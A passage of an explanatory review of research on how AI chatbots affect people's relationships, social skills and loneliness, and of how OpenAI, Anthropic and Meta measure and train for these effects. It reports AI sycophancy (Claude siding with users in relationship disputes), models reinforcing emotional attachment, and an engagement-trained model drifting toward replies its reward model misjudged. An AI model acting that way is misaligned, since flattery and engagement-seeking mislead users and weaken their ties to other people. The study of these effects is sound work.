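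The researchers varied the situations experimentally, so the lower ratings can be attributed to the mention of AI. But the participants only imagined what they would do. Some of the effect also follows almost by logic alone, since a person who already has ten ideas from an AI needs fewer from a colleague. The finding about connection is more informative, because needing less help doesn't by itself make a colleague feel more distant.

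Participants were also more willing to ask for help when they used AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see them using it, than when they used it privately. An employer might therefore preserve some conversations between colleagues without banning the tool. But Chow and colleagues warn against simply making all AI use visible, because other research they review found that people think less of colleagues who use AI.

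Asking colleagues for help less often isn't always a loss, because every request takes up someone else's time. Researchers on office work call the effect of too many requests "collaborative overload". Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the people who gave up AI, so the experiment did not record how their requests affected colleagues, who may have enjoyed the company or gone home late.

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, mostly students, keep a diary through four working days without them. Participants assumed that others would find their questions tiresome. One was afraid of being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers people with questions they could easily look up. The break pushed some of them to ask anyway, and two found people more helpful than the AI had been. Ten volunteers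 can't show how common this fear is, but it suggests how the habit of not asking people could sustain itself. Once everyone has an assistant, asking a colleague a simple question could start to look lazy, so people would do it less.

### What happened when people left Facebook

The design comes from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who deactivated spent less time online and more time socializing with family and friends, and their subjective well-being improved. They also watched more television alone, knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. After the experiment, they still used Facebook much less than the control group.

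In both experiments, people saw more of each other after giving up a technology, and many didn't fully return to it. But the reasons they socialized more probably differ. Leaving Facebook frees time, which people can spend with friends or watching television. Giving up an AI assistant tends to take up time, because people still have to write their emails. Free time is therefore unlikely to explain the extra socializing, which makes it more plausible that people were asking each other for help or deliberately trying to socialize.

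Leaving Facebook adds some contact with people but removes other contact, because Facebook is also a way to reach friends. Giving up ChatGPT removes no human contact, so we might expect a break from AI to reduce loneliness more reliably than a break from Facebook, at least among people who use AI for work.

A later and much larger study shows how small such effects can be. In two experiments before the 2020 election, Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) had people give up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while control groups gave it up for only the first week. According to Northeastern University, nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users took part. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram.

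The AI experiment detected no effect on mood, but an improvement as large as the one from giving up Facebook could easily have gone undetected, since the 95% interval for emotional state at the follow-up runs from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD. Giving up AI may well improve people's mood slightly, or not at all.

### Why removal is not adoption in reverse

We could infer from this result that adopting ChatGPT made these people 0.10 SD lonelier only if people who lose an assistant go back to living as they did before they had one. They have little reason to do that when they lose it for just two weeks.

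One participant in the Korean diary study said she had put things off while she was without AI and should start on them now that the study was over. Others accepted lower standards or gave up on a task, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Oh and colleagues conclude that people had reorganized their work around instant help, so losing it suddenly disrupted them in ways that never having had it would not.

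Suppose Marta used to ask her colleagues ten questions a week, and now asks them four and an AI assistant six. In each week of a two-week break from the assistant, she postpones three of those six, looks up two and asks a colleague one. The break restores only one of the six weekly conversations she lost when she adopted the assistant. An experimenter who used the effect of removing the assistant to estimate the effect of adopting it would put the loss at one conversation a week instead of six.

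The error could also go the other way. If Marta uses the break to catch up with everyone, she may have eight more conversations a week than usual, which is more than the assistant had displaced and probably more than she would keep up for a year.

Other people's habits also matter, because a deactivation experiment takes AI from one person while their colleagues keep it, and those colleagues may have got used to being interrupted less. One of the Korean students said that even his professor now told him to use a language model for paperwork. If the whole laboratory had stopped using AI, more people might have been willing to talk through the work with him, or more people might simply have been short of time.

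Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, and they suggest that the effects may change as assistants become part of daily life. This is possible, but the study did not randomize how long people had used ChatGPT. Early users may differ in their jobs or temperament, and may have had more contact to regain for that reason.

Testing longer breaks would help explain this. Researchers could assign people to two, six or twelve weeks without AI. During the longer breaks, people would eventually have to find another way to do the tasks they had postponed. If contact kept rising after the second week, that would suggest people were slowly rebuilding the habit of asking each other. If it peaked in the first two weeks and then fell, much of the original effect probably came from the novelty of taking a break.

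## Trials that test social skill itself

People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time with others, but the researchers didn't observe how they behaved together. Someone who has stopped asking colleagues for help may or may not have become worse at it, and researchers have to record people talking to find out. Those who have done so mostly tested programs designed for practising difficult conversations, so their results show what AI can teach people who set out to learn. People who chat with ChatGPT after work may not learn the same skills.

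### One practice session, step by step

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents a program of the same name that simulates an argument and coaches the user through it. The program is based on a theory of negotiation that sorts messages into eight strategies, including making concrete proposals and appealing to interests (what each side wants or needs), rights (rules and fairness) or power (threats). Threats tend to provoke more threats, while talking about interests makes a settlement more likely.

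Suppose Marta, from the earlier example, uses the program to prepare for a talk with the colleague who is often late.

1. **Setting.** She watches a short video about the strategies, then describes her own conflict or picks one of 12 ready-made ones.
2. **Opening.** The simulated colleague starts out angry and threatens to complain about her to their manager.
3. **Recognition.** Marta has to name the strategy her colleague used, which is power. After two wrong answers, she gets a multiple-choice question.
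4. **Reply.** She threatens to complain first. The program labels her message as power too.
5. **Alternatives.** The program writes other replies for her, such as one asking what makes the mornings difficult, and scores each from 1 (most likely to escalate the conflict) to 5 (least likely). She can preview how her colleague would react to each of them.
6. **Ending.** She sends one of the replies, and the argument continues until the colleague is satisfied and the program alerts her. If it goes badly, she can start again.

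Marta's session has a goal, an opponent who resists, feedback on each message and an end point. If she told a chatbot about her colleague, she would probably get sympathy and advice, and the conversation could go on for as long as she liked. She could ask the chatbot to play the colleague, which would give her a goal, but the resistance might not last.

Shaikh and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, the model behind their program. Two of them ranked replies from four versions of the simulation without knowing which version had produced each reply. Each version's score was its average reciprocal rank, which ranges from 0.25 (always last) to 1 (always first). During the first three turns, GPT-4 simply told to play the part did about as well as the full program (0.60 and 0.58). Over the last three messages, it scored 0.29 while the full program scored 0.82, because plain GPT-4 gave in even when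 the user had offered nothing. Someone who rehearsed with it might find it convincing at first and then learn that any approach works. Newer models may hold out longer.

Feedback also seems to matter. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, either with or without AI feedback. The feedback group scored 0.72 SD higher on empathy, and empathy declined in the group that only practised, so practice alone can teach bad habits. But in the pilot study for *FaciliTrain* (2026), people learned techniques for leading group discussions about equally well with AI feedback and by practising on their own, although a pilot can easily miss a moderate difference.

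### Four randomized trials

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether practice with Rehearsal changed how people handled an argument with a person. Three other teams have run similar trials of other skills. In *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), health workers and students practised giving bad news to SOPHIE, an animated patient who does not know that her lung cancer is incurable. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), people practised comforting a simulated stranger who had, for example, lost a job or a parent.

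Lynn Kern Koegel and colleagues at Stanford tested Noora, a chatbot for autistic people who want help responding to others' feelings. In one example from Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), Noora says it feels tired and can't concentrate. The user first judges whether the statement is positive, neutral or negative, then replies, and Noora either confirms that the reply was empathetic or suggests a better one. Users did ten such exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results below.

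| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Test | Who scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues (Rehearsal) | 40 adults | Same video and notes, no practice | Text argument with a researcher | Two of the researchers | Appeals to interests: 3.0 per person with practice, 1.5 without. Threats: 1.0 and 2.9 |
| Haut and colleagues (SOPHIE) | 51 health workers and students | Reading material | Video call with an actor playing a patient | The actor and four blinded raters | Gain of 0.15 with practice, 0.06 without, on a scale from 0 to 1 (*d* = 0.92) |
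| Koegel and colleagues (Noora) | 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 | Waiting list | 20-minute video call with a team member | Independent raters | Empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51%, with almost no change on the waiting list |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | Practice without feedback | Four-minute text chats with an AI | A language model | 0.98 SD more empathic with an AI coach |

In the first three trials, people who had practised with software did better in a conversation with another person. This is the best evidence so far that AI can build a relational skill. The trials were small, so the estimates are imprecise. For example, Shaikh and colleagues' test statistic for appeals to interests implies a difference of about 1.2 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.9. The Rehearsal group also trained for longer, which may explain part of its advantage.

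The size of SOPHIE's benefit depends on how it is calculated. After training, the SOPHIE group averaged 0.67 and the reading group 0.65. The SOPHIE group gained 0.09 more because it had started lower, at 0.52 against 0.59. Low scores tend to rise on a second test, and some of the extra gain could come from that. Judging by the control group's figures, about 70% of a gap between two people persists from one test to the next. On that assumption, the benefit of SOPHIE would be about 0.07 (0.02 + 0.7 × 0.07) instead of 0.09, which is still worthwhile for less than half an hour of practice.

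### What the scores capture

In all four trials, people or models scored the conversations for the behaviour that the software had taught. This is reasonable if the behaviour is good for relationships, but someone could use the right phrases and still sound false. One participant in the Rehearsal trial's control group feared that people who try techniques they have read about "end up sounding like brainwashed robots".

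Kumar and colleagues had the largest sample of these trials and the most thorough check on AI scoring, but their participants never talked to a person. GPT-4o played a troubled stranger, coached the participants and scored them. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two participants' conversations. The wider the gap between the two scores, the more often people chose the higher-scoring conversation.

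They conclude that an observer would prefer a coached conversation about two thirds of the time, given the coach's average effect of about 2.9 points. But their regression puts the chance at 51% for a one-point gap and 65% for a five-point gap, which implies about 58% for 2.9 points. A listener may therefore find the effect hard to notice, even though it is nearly one standard deviation. Among people with an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without feedback.

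Another group watched two videos by a human coach, 92 seconds in all, and improved by 0.55 SD. The videos reduced unwanted advice about as much as the AI coach did (0.56 and 0.57 SD). People who had both the videos and the AI coach improved by 1.26 SD.

Kumar and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of how they come across. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown the other person a lot of understanding, but the language model rated only 9% of them as having done so. People who described themselves as empathetic scored no better than others. In the Rehearsal trial, participants rated themselves as less cooperative after the final argument, even those who had become more cooperative, perhaps because they had learned to notice their own threats.

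User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test. *SocialWise* (2026), which describes another practice program for autistic people, reports that 34 users rated the program's helpfulness 4.15 out of 5 and that all would recommend it. Participants in Kumar's trial would probably have rated their own empathy just as highly before any coaching.

### From the test to daily life

Most of these tests took place immediately after training, and Noora's came at the end of four weeks of practice. Shaikh and colleagues therefore claim only that the skill carries over to a similar task soon after training. Haut and colleagues did not measure whether clinicians kept their skills.

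A second study by Koegel's team, of three autistic interns at a hospital, came closest to testing social skill in daily life. During ordinary shifts, job coaches mentioned a mistake at work or said they felt overwhelmed, without warning the interns that this was a test, and recorded how they responded. The interns began using Noora at different times, so if each improved soon after starting, a coincidence such as a friendlier month on the ward would be an unlikely explanation. According to Dolan, one intern went from about 50% empathetic replies to between 75% and 100%, and the other two also improved markedly. But the job coaches who recorded the responses may have known who had started using Noora, and the interns were still practising several days a week. Nobody tested whether the interns kept replying with empathy after they stopped practising, or whether their colleagues liked them better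 for it.

Having a skill also doesn't mean that someone will use it. Two people who had practised with Rehearsal did well on a written quiz about the strategies but appealed to interests only once in the final argument. One explained that their opponent had been rude from the start and they didn't want such a person to win.

Noora's users had asked for help with other people's expectations, but autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Wigdor and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to train non-autistic people. That could be fairer than training only autistic people, and a workplace could combine it with a program such as Noora.

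### An AI member that talks the most

In "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate", published in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied an AI that joined a group as a member and did not try to teach anyone. Undergraduates had 18 minutes of text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 17 teams had three students each, and 16 had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student.

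The researchers used software to estimate how much each person's messages picked up on what teammates had written. This responsivity score averaged 0.065 in teams with an AI and 0.098 in all-human teams. Teammates also picked up on students' own ideas less in teams with an AI (0.068 against 0.099). Students in these teams felt that influence was less equally shared. They also felt less belonging (4.58 against 5.27), although this difference was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams and contributed less new information than the students did.

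The students responded less to each other while an AI was taking up much of the conversation, which is a small-scale example of displacement. But Nixon and colleagues did not test whether the students had become less able to respond. Testing that would require moving the same students into an all-human team afterwards and seeing whether the difference persisted.

The teams with an AI also had one fewer human, so the comparison changes two things at once. A student in a team of three people has two others to respond to and be encouraged by, instead of one. Group size doesn't easily explain everything, though, because we would expect each person to say more in a pair than in a group of three, and the students in AI teams said less. Adding the AI to teams of three students, or comparing the AI teams with pairs working alone, would separate the effect of the AI from that of group size.

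The AI's behaviour may matter more than its being an AI. Scott Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026) that the researchers tested one small model with one talkative persona and never varied how much it talked. Students felt less valued in teams where the AI took up more of the conversation (*r* = −0.52). With 16 teams, the 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03. The cause could also run the other way, since an AI fills more of the chat when the students are already quiet. A useful control would be a human member told to talk just as much. If students stopped responding to each other in that group too, a quieter AI might do no harm.

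Other experiments with AI teammates have had mixed results. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), neither a supportive nor a contrarian AI changed how many messages learners wrote or how equally they took part, although counting messages could miss a drop in responsiveness. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, but human pairs devoted a 23% higher share of their messages to interpersonal matters. Because the people with an AI had no human partner, this result shows how people talk to software but can't show how software affects their friendships.

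An irritating AI might even bring people together. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports the strongest social cohesion in teams whose AI was unhelpful and sounded robotic, apparently because people could treat it as an outsider. Cohesion was low when an equally unhelpful AI sounded human. The evidence for cohesion is the pronouns people used, which are a weak measure of how close they felt. But if the outsider explanation is right, giving an AI the persona of a fellow student, as Nixon and colleagues did, could be part of the problem.

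Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team widened during the session, but the session lasted only eighteen minutes, too short to tell whether the gap would fade as people got used to the AI. *Out of sync* (2026) studied groups that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. People's view of their team's collaboration improved over that time, although they rated the AI's helpfulness low. Groups often get on better as members become familiar with each other, so the improvement doesn't show that the AI helped, but it is evidence against the idea that an AI member steadily makes a team work less well together.

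### Teenagers

Most of the trials of social skill enrolled adults, as did the longer trials of companions and assistants. Confiding in a chatbot for a year may make an adult worse at talking to friends, but a fourteen-year-old who does the same may miss the period in which people usually learn how.

Thao Ha and colleagues at Arizona State University, including two high school students, make this argument in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* (2026). They expect two kinds of harm, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). In the first, relational displacement, teenagers take hard conversations to an AI instead of the person concerned, so they get less practice at settling conflicts, setting boundaries and seeing another point of view. Teenagers told the researchers about peers who sought a chatbot's validation after an argument with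 a partner, or asked it for homework help instead of asking a classmate.

The second, maladaptive relational learning, is that teenagers come to expect friends and partners to be as available and approving as a chatbot. The evidence that this happens to adults is indirect, but teenagers might be more susceptible because they have fewer relationships to compare a chatbot with. Ha and colleagues worry that these expectations could leave teenagers more vulnerable to rejection and even to dating violence.

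These are reasons for concern, and the examples come from teenagers themselves, but nobody has yet shown that chatbots make teenagers worse at relationships. There are also reasons to doubt the harm would be large. Teenagers spend most weekdays among people their own age, whether they want to or not, so a chatbot may displace less of their contact than it would for an adult who lives alone and works from home. Ha and colleagues also expect benefits for teenagers with little access to support, such as those in rural areas or without a counsellor, and think a well-designed AI could send teenagers back to other people.

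Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots, but not how they use them. A Pew survey cited by ASU News found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. A Common Sense Media survey cited by Scientific American found that 72% had used companion chatbots and 33% had relationships or friendships with them. The second survey's figure is higher even though companions are only one kind of chatbot, so it must have used a broad definition of a companion or reached a different group of teenagers.

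Long-term data are still to come. Ha is recruiting 300 teenagers and their romantic partners for a study that will use phone data to follow them for 18 months. Recording both partners can help to separate raised expectations from changed behaviour. But the study will leave out teenagers who have no partner, including any who have a chatbot instead. It is also observational, so self-selection could bias its results.

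The experimental evidence on minors comes mostly from tools for those with a diagnosis. Noora's trial included autistic people from the age of 11. A review of randomized trials, *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, describes one in which children with ADHD became more cooperative with their parents after reading with a chatbot. In *Using natural language processing to support digital communication* (Algahtani, 2026), 16 autistic people aged 15 to 28 used a program that helped them interpret messages and express themselves. Their communication became clearer over eight weeks, but they had the program's help throughout, so they may not have learned to manage without it. Studies of young people often start at 18. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), which describes AI-steered conversations for assessing skills such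 as conflict resolution, had 188 participants aged 18 to 25.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers could ask teenagers who already use a chatbot for personal problems to stop for a school term, while a comparison group carries on. This would be easier to defend than assigning companion chatbots to fourteen-year-olds for a year, which few ethics committees would allow. Before and after the term, researchers could record each teenager discussing a real disagreement with a friend, and have raters who don't know which group the teenager is in score how well the two listen to each other.

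## What AI developers measure now

AI developers mostly score how their models behave, whereas researchers who test social skill record people in conversation and score how those people behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of how their models respond when users grow attached to a chatbot or ask for advice about other people, and both have used what they learned to train later models.

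### How OpenAI defines and counts emotional reliance

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), emotional reliance becomes a concern when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is stricter than the "dependency" profile in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which did not require such harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of all messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same share would be about 1.5 million people.

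OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count, because a detector that catches most of them also raises false alarms. Suppose 0.10% of users are unhealthily attached, and the detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.15% of all users. A detector that raises no false alarms but misses half the cases would also flag 0.15% if the true share were 0.30%. Detection also depends on what people write, so Marta, from the earlier example, would probably not be counted if she stopped ringing her sister but never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

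### Who grades the replies

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and uses them to train and test its models. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the models' answers. Language models do the routine grading.

In one published example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT says it is there to add to what the user gets from people, not replace it, and that people can surprise and challenge the user. It then asks why talking to it feels easier. That question might help the user think about their friendships, but it also invites them to keep chatting. Someone grading the reply can't tell whether the user called a friend afterward.

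OpenAI evaluated its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways. The first row of the table comes from the scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.)

| Evidence | Older model | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Language models grading more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 95% |
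| OpenAI's estimate from live use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% |
| Clinicians rating 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians used a different older model for comparison, so their result doesn't contradict the others, but they were the only human judges and they found the smallest improvement. Across the three sensitive subjects they rated, two clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. A score of 97.6% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide closely, but clinicians might approve of fewer of its replies.

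The test also favours newer models, because OpenAI built it around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 10 conversations in 100, with no overlap. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, though neither is better overall. The estimate from live use avoids this problem, so much of the improvement is probably real.

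### Tests with simulated users

In the first test, the model only wrote the next reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI now also has a program play a difficult user, so the conversation can develop in response to the model's replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports emotional reliance scores, where higher is better, of 85.7% for GPT-5.1, 98.5% for GPT-5.4, 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of unacceptable messages was almost six times as high for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, so a newer model isn't always safer in this respect.

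A per-message score can make conversations look better than they are. If each conversation has 20 replies, and each reply has a 95.3% chance of being acceptable independently of the rest, the chance that all 20 are acceptable is 0.953²⁰, or about 38%. About 62% of conversations would then contain at least one bad reply. If the bad replies instead all fell in conversations where every reply was bad, only 4.7% of conversations would be affected. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

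OpenAI reports that its voice models' score for emotional reliance improved from 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode to 0.91 for the newer GPT-Live-1 on a separate set of artificial prompts. OpenAI studied the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode in 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated conversations. It also describes new training for users who are, or appear to be, under 18. With these users, the model should avoid romantic role-play, not present itself as a substitute for relationships, and encourage those who seem to need more support to turn to parents, teachers or other trusted people. Astra also did better on OpenAI's separate test of whether the model follows these rules. Following them may well protect teenagers, but finding out would require a study of teenagers, like the deactivation experiment described earlier.

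### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic has focused on sycophancy. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

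A language model checked each conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones, more than any other topic, so Anthropic chose to work on them first.

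In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest. Claude's agreement with one-sided accounts resembles the endorsing replies that made people less willing to apologize in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Anthropic looked for reasons why Claude was more sycophantic in conversations about relationships and found that users objected to its answers more often there (in 21% of conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected and 9% where they didn't. But the extra objections explain little of the gap between topics. If an objection raises the chance of sycophancy by nine percentage points, six points more objections would add only about half a point to the sycophancy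 rate, which is some 18 points higher for relationships than for everything else. Objections may have a stronger effect when the subject is a relationship. Hearing only one side of the story, the other cause Anthropic suggested, could matter more.

Anthropic used the findings to train Claude. It wrote artificial scenarios about relationships in which users pressed Claude in the ways users had in real conversations. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic used this training for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time.

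To test the result, researchers used real conversations that users had shared as feedback, choosing ones where earlier versions had been sycophantic. They gave the new models the first part of each conversation as though the models had written the earlier replies themselves, which makes it harder for them to change direction. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to the new scenarios, because many things change between models. Because the test was deliberately difficult, the rate in everyday relationship conversations may have fallen by more or less than half.

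In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Transcripts therefore can't show whether Claude displaced other sources of support. The company suggests interviewing people afterwards, which would reveal what they did next, though they may not know whom they would have asked without Claude.

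### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks by outside researchers allow comparisons between models from different companies. Three deal with companionship or well-being, and an invented message from Marta shows how they differ: "You understand me better than my sister does, so I've stopped ringing her."

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and sorts models' replies into three classes. If Marta's message were one of the prompts, "I'll always be here for you" would probably count as reinforcing companionship, and "I'm a program and can't replace your sister" as maintaining a boundary. A few tips on making phone calls might count as neutral. Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. However, a reply can do both, just as a friend might comfort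 Marta and then tell her to ring her sister. Kaffee and colleagues stress that users need emotional support as well as boundaries.

*CompanionBench* (2026) tests models in longer conversations, in Chinese and English, and tries to distinguish real support from a display of warmth. A model could earn credit for judging when to sympathize with Marta and when to question her decision. Models designed for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom, which a benchmark that scored only warmth would not have shown.

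*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes the broadest of the three. ImpactBench has 809 metrics, each of which pairs an observable behaviour with a label of good or bad. One could be "encourages the user to contact someone they have mentioned", labelled good. A simulated Marta would talk to the model being tested for several turns, and a language model would judge whether the behaviour appeared. When human experts checked some of the judge's verdicts, a majority agreed with it in 83.3% of cases.

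Ten models took part in 48,540 conversations, or six per model for each metric. That is too few to measure a single behaviour precisely. A model that encouraged Marta in three of six conversations might do so anywhere from 12% to 88% of the time. Averages over hundreds of metrics are more reliable. The models showed good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided bad ones in 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength, while helping users learn and develop skills was the weakest area. If that weakness extends to social skills, ordinary chatbots may comfort people after a quarrel without helping them learn to handle future quarrels better.

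The research organisation Transluce has tested a wider range of models, 77 versions in all, including some from Google DeepMind and Meta. But its simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and a model that handles such a crisis well can still encourage a lonely person to give up on their friends.

### Legal reporting duties

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The law does not require figures on users' loneliness or contact with other people.

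In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that went further in one respect, by calling on companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service. Those assessments would not measure users' relationships with other people.

### Scoring replies and measuring people

All these measures record either what a company or its model does, or something about the person using it.

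| Measure | What it records | Side |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pass rates and clinician ratings | The model's replies | Behaviour |
| Anthropic's sycophancy rates | The model's replies | Behaviour |
| INTIMA, *CompanionBench*, ImpactBench, MentalHealthBench and Transluce's test | The model's replies, mostly to simulated users or written prompts | Behaviour |
| The rating of 100 models by Kirk and colleagues | The model's replies | Behaviour |
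| Reports under SB 243 | Referrals and procedures | Behaviour |
| OpenAI's 0.15% estimate | Signs of attachment in what users write | User, but only during the chat |
| Loneliness scales, social diaries, satisfaction ratings, recorded conversations with people | Users' feelings, contact and skill | User, outside the chat |

OpenAI has used measures from the table's last row in research, including its trial with the MIT Media Lab, but the tests it describes for new models score the models' replies.

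One of OpenAI's methods uses real conversations. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI took users' past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write its own final reply to each. The users never saw these replies, so nobody can observe what they would have done after reading them.

Scoring replies would be enough if better scores reliably led to better outcomes, but the trials give mixed evidence that they do. Changing how strongly a model seeks a relationship should greatly affect its INTIMA score, but it made no clear difference to social health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Satisfaction ratings in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues give somewhat better support for reducing sycophancy.

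The tests also miss practical use almost entirely, though the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that such use can displace contact with people. If someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother, a correct recipe would rate well by any of these standards, even if over time such replies replaced a thousand short conversations.

Measuring outcomes is much harder, as a rough calculation shows. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, satisfaction differed by 0.20 SD between the sycophantic and neutral versions. If a developer halved the rate of sycophancy in everyday relationship conversations from 25% to 12.5%, and the effect were proportional to the rate, satisfaction would rise by 0.20 × 0.125, or 0.025 SD. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that would need about 25,000 people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them, but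 the results would take weeks. A language model can grade that many replies in a day.

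## Using relational outcomes as training targets

To train a model to leave people better connected to each other, a developer would need to measure that outcome as a number. But the outcome happens weeks after the conversation and away from the chatbot. Some developers already train models on what users do next, though so far mainly to keep them chatting.

### How a reward changes a model

Developers can train a model with a reward, which is a score for each reply. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Simplified, the process has three steps:

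1. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the more engaging one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people pick. The predicted probability that they pick reply A over reply B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%.
3. The chat model writes several replies to a message, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the replies with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

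If Marta, from the earlier example, writes that her colleague has let her down again, the model might draft four replies that score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If the first reply took her side, the model also becomes slightly more likely to take the next user's side. Over many steps, the model learns whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour nobody meant to reward.

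Meta's goal was engagement. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' behaviour. They used two of these predictions to select replies for training, namely whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In randomized seven-day tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, and the best raised the amount of use among active users by 19.4%.

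Version 12 was the exception. On messages from real users, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. They found the problem within a week because engagement takes only a week to measure, but a similar mistake about a model's effect on friendships could go unnoticed for months.

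### Three places for a relational outcome

The simplest option is to test a new model before release. The developer randomly assigns consenting users to the current model or the new one for, say, four weeks, then asks both groups how much time they spend with other people. If the group using the new model reports less time, the developer holds the model back. The developer doesn't train the model on the answers, so it has little opportunity to learn to game them.

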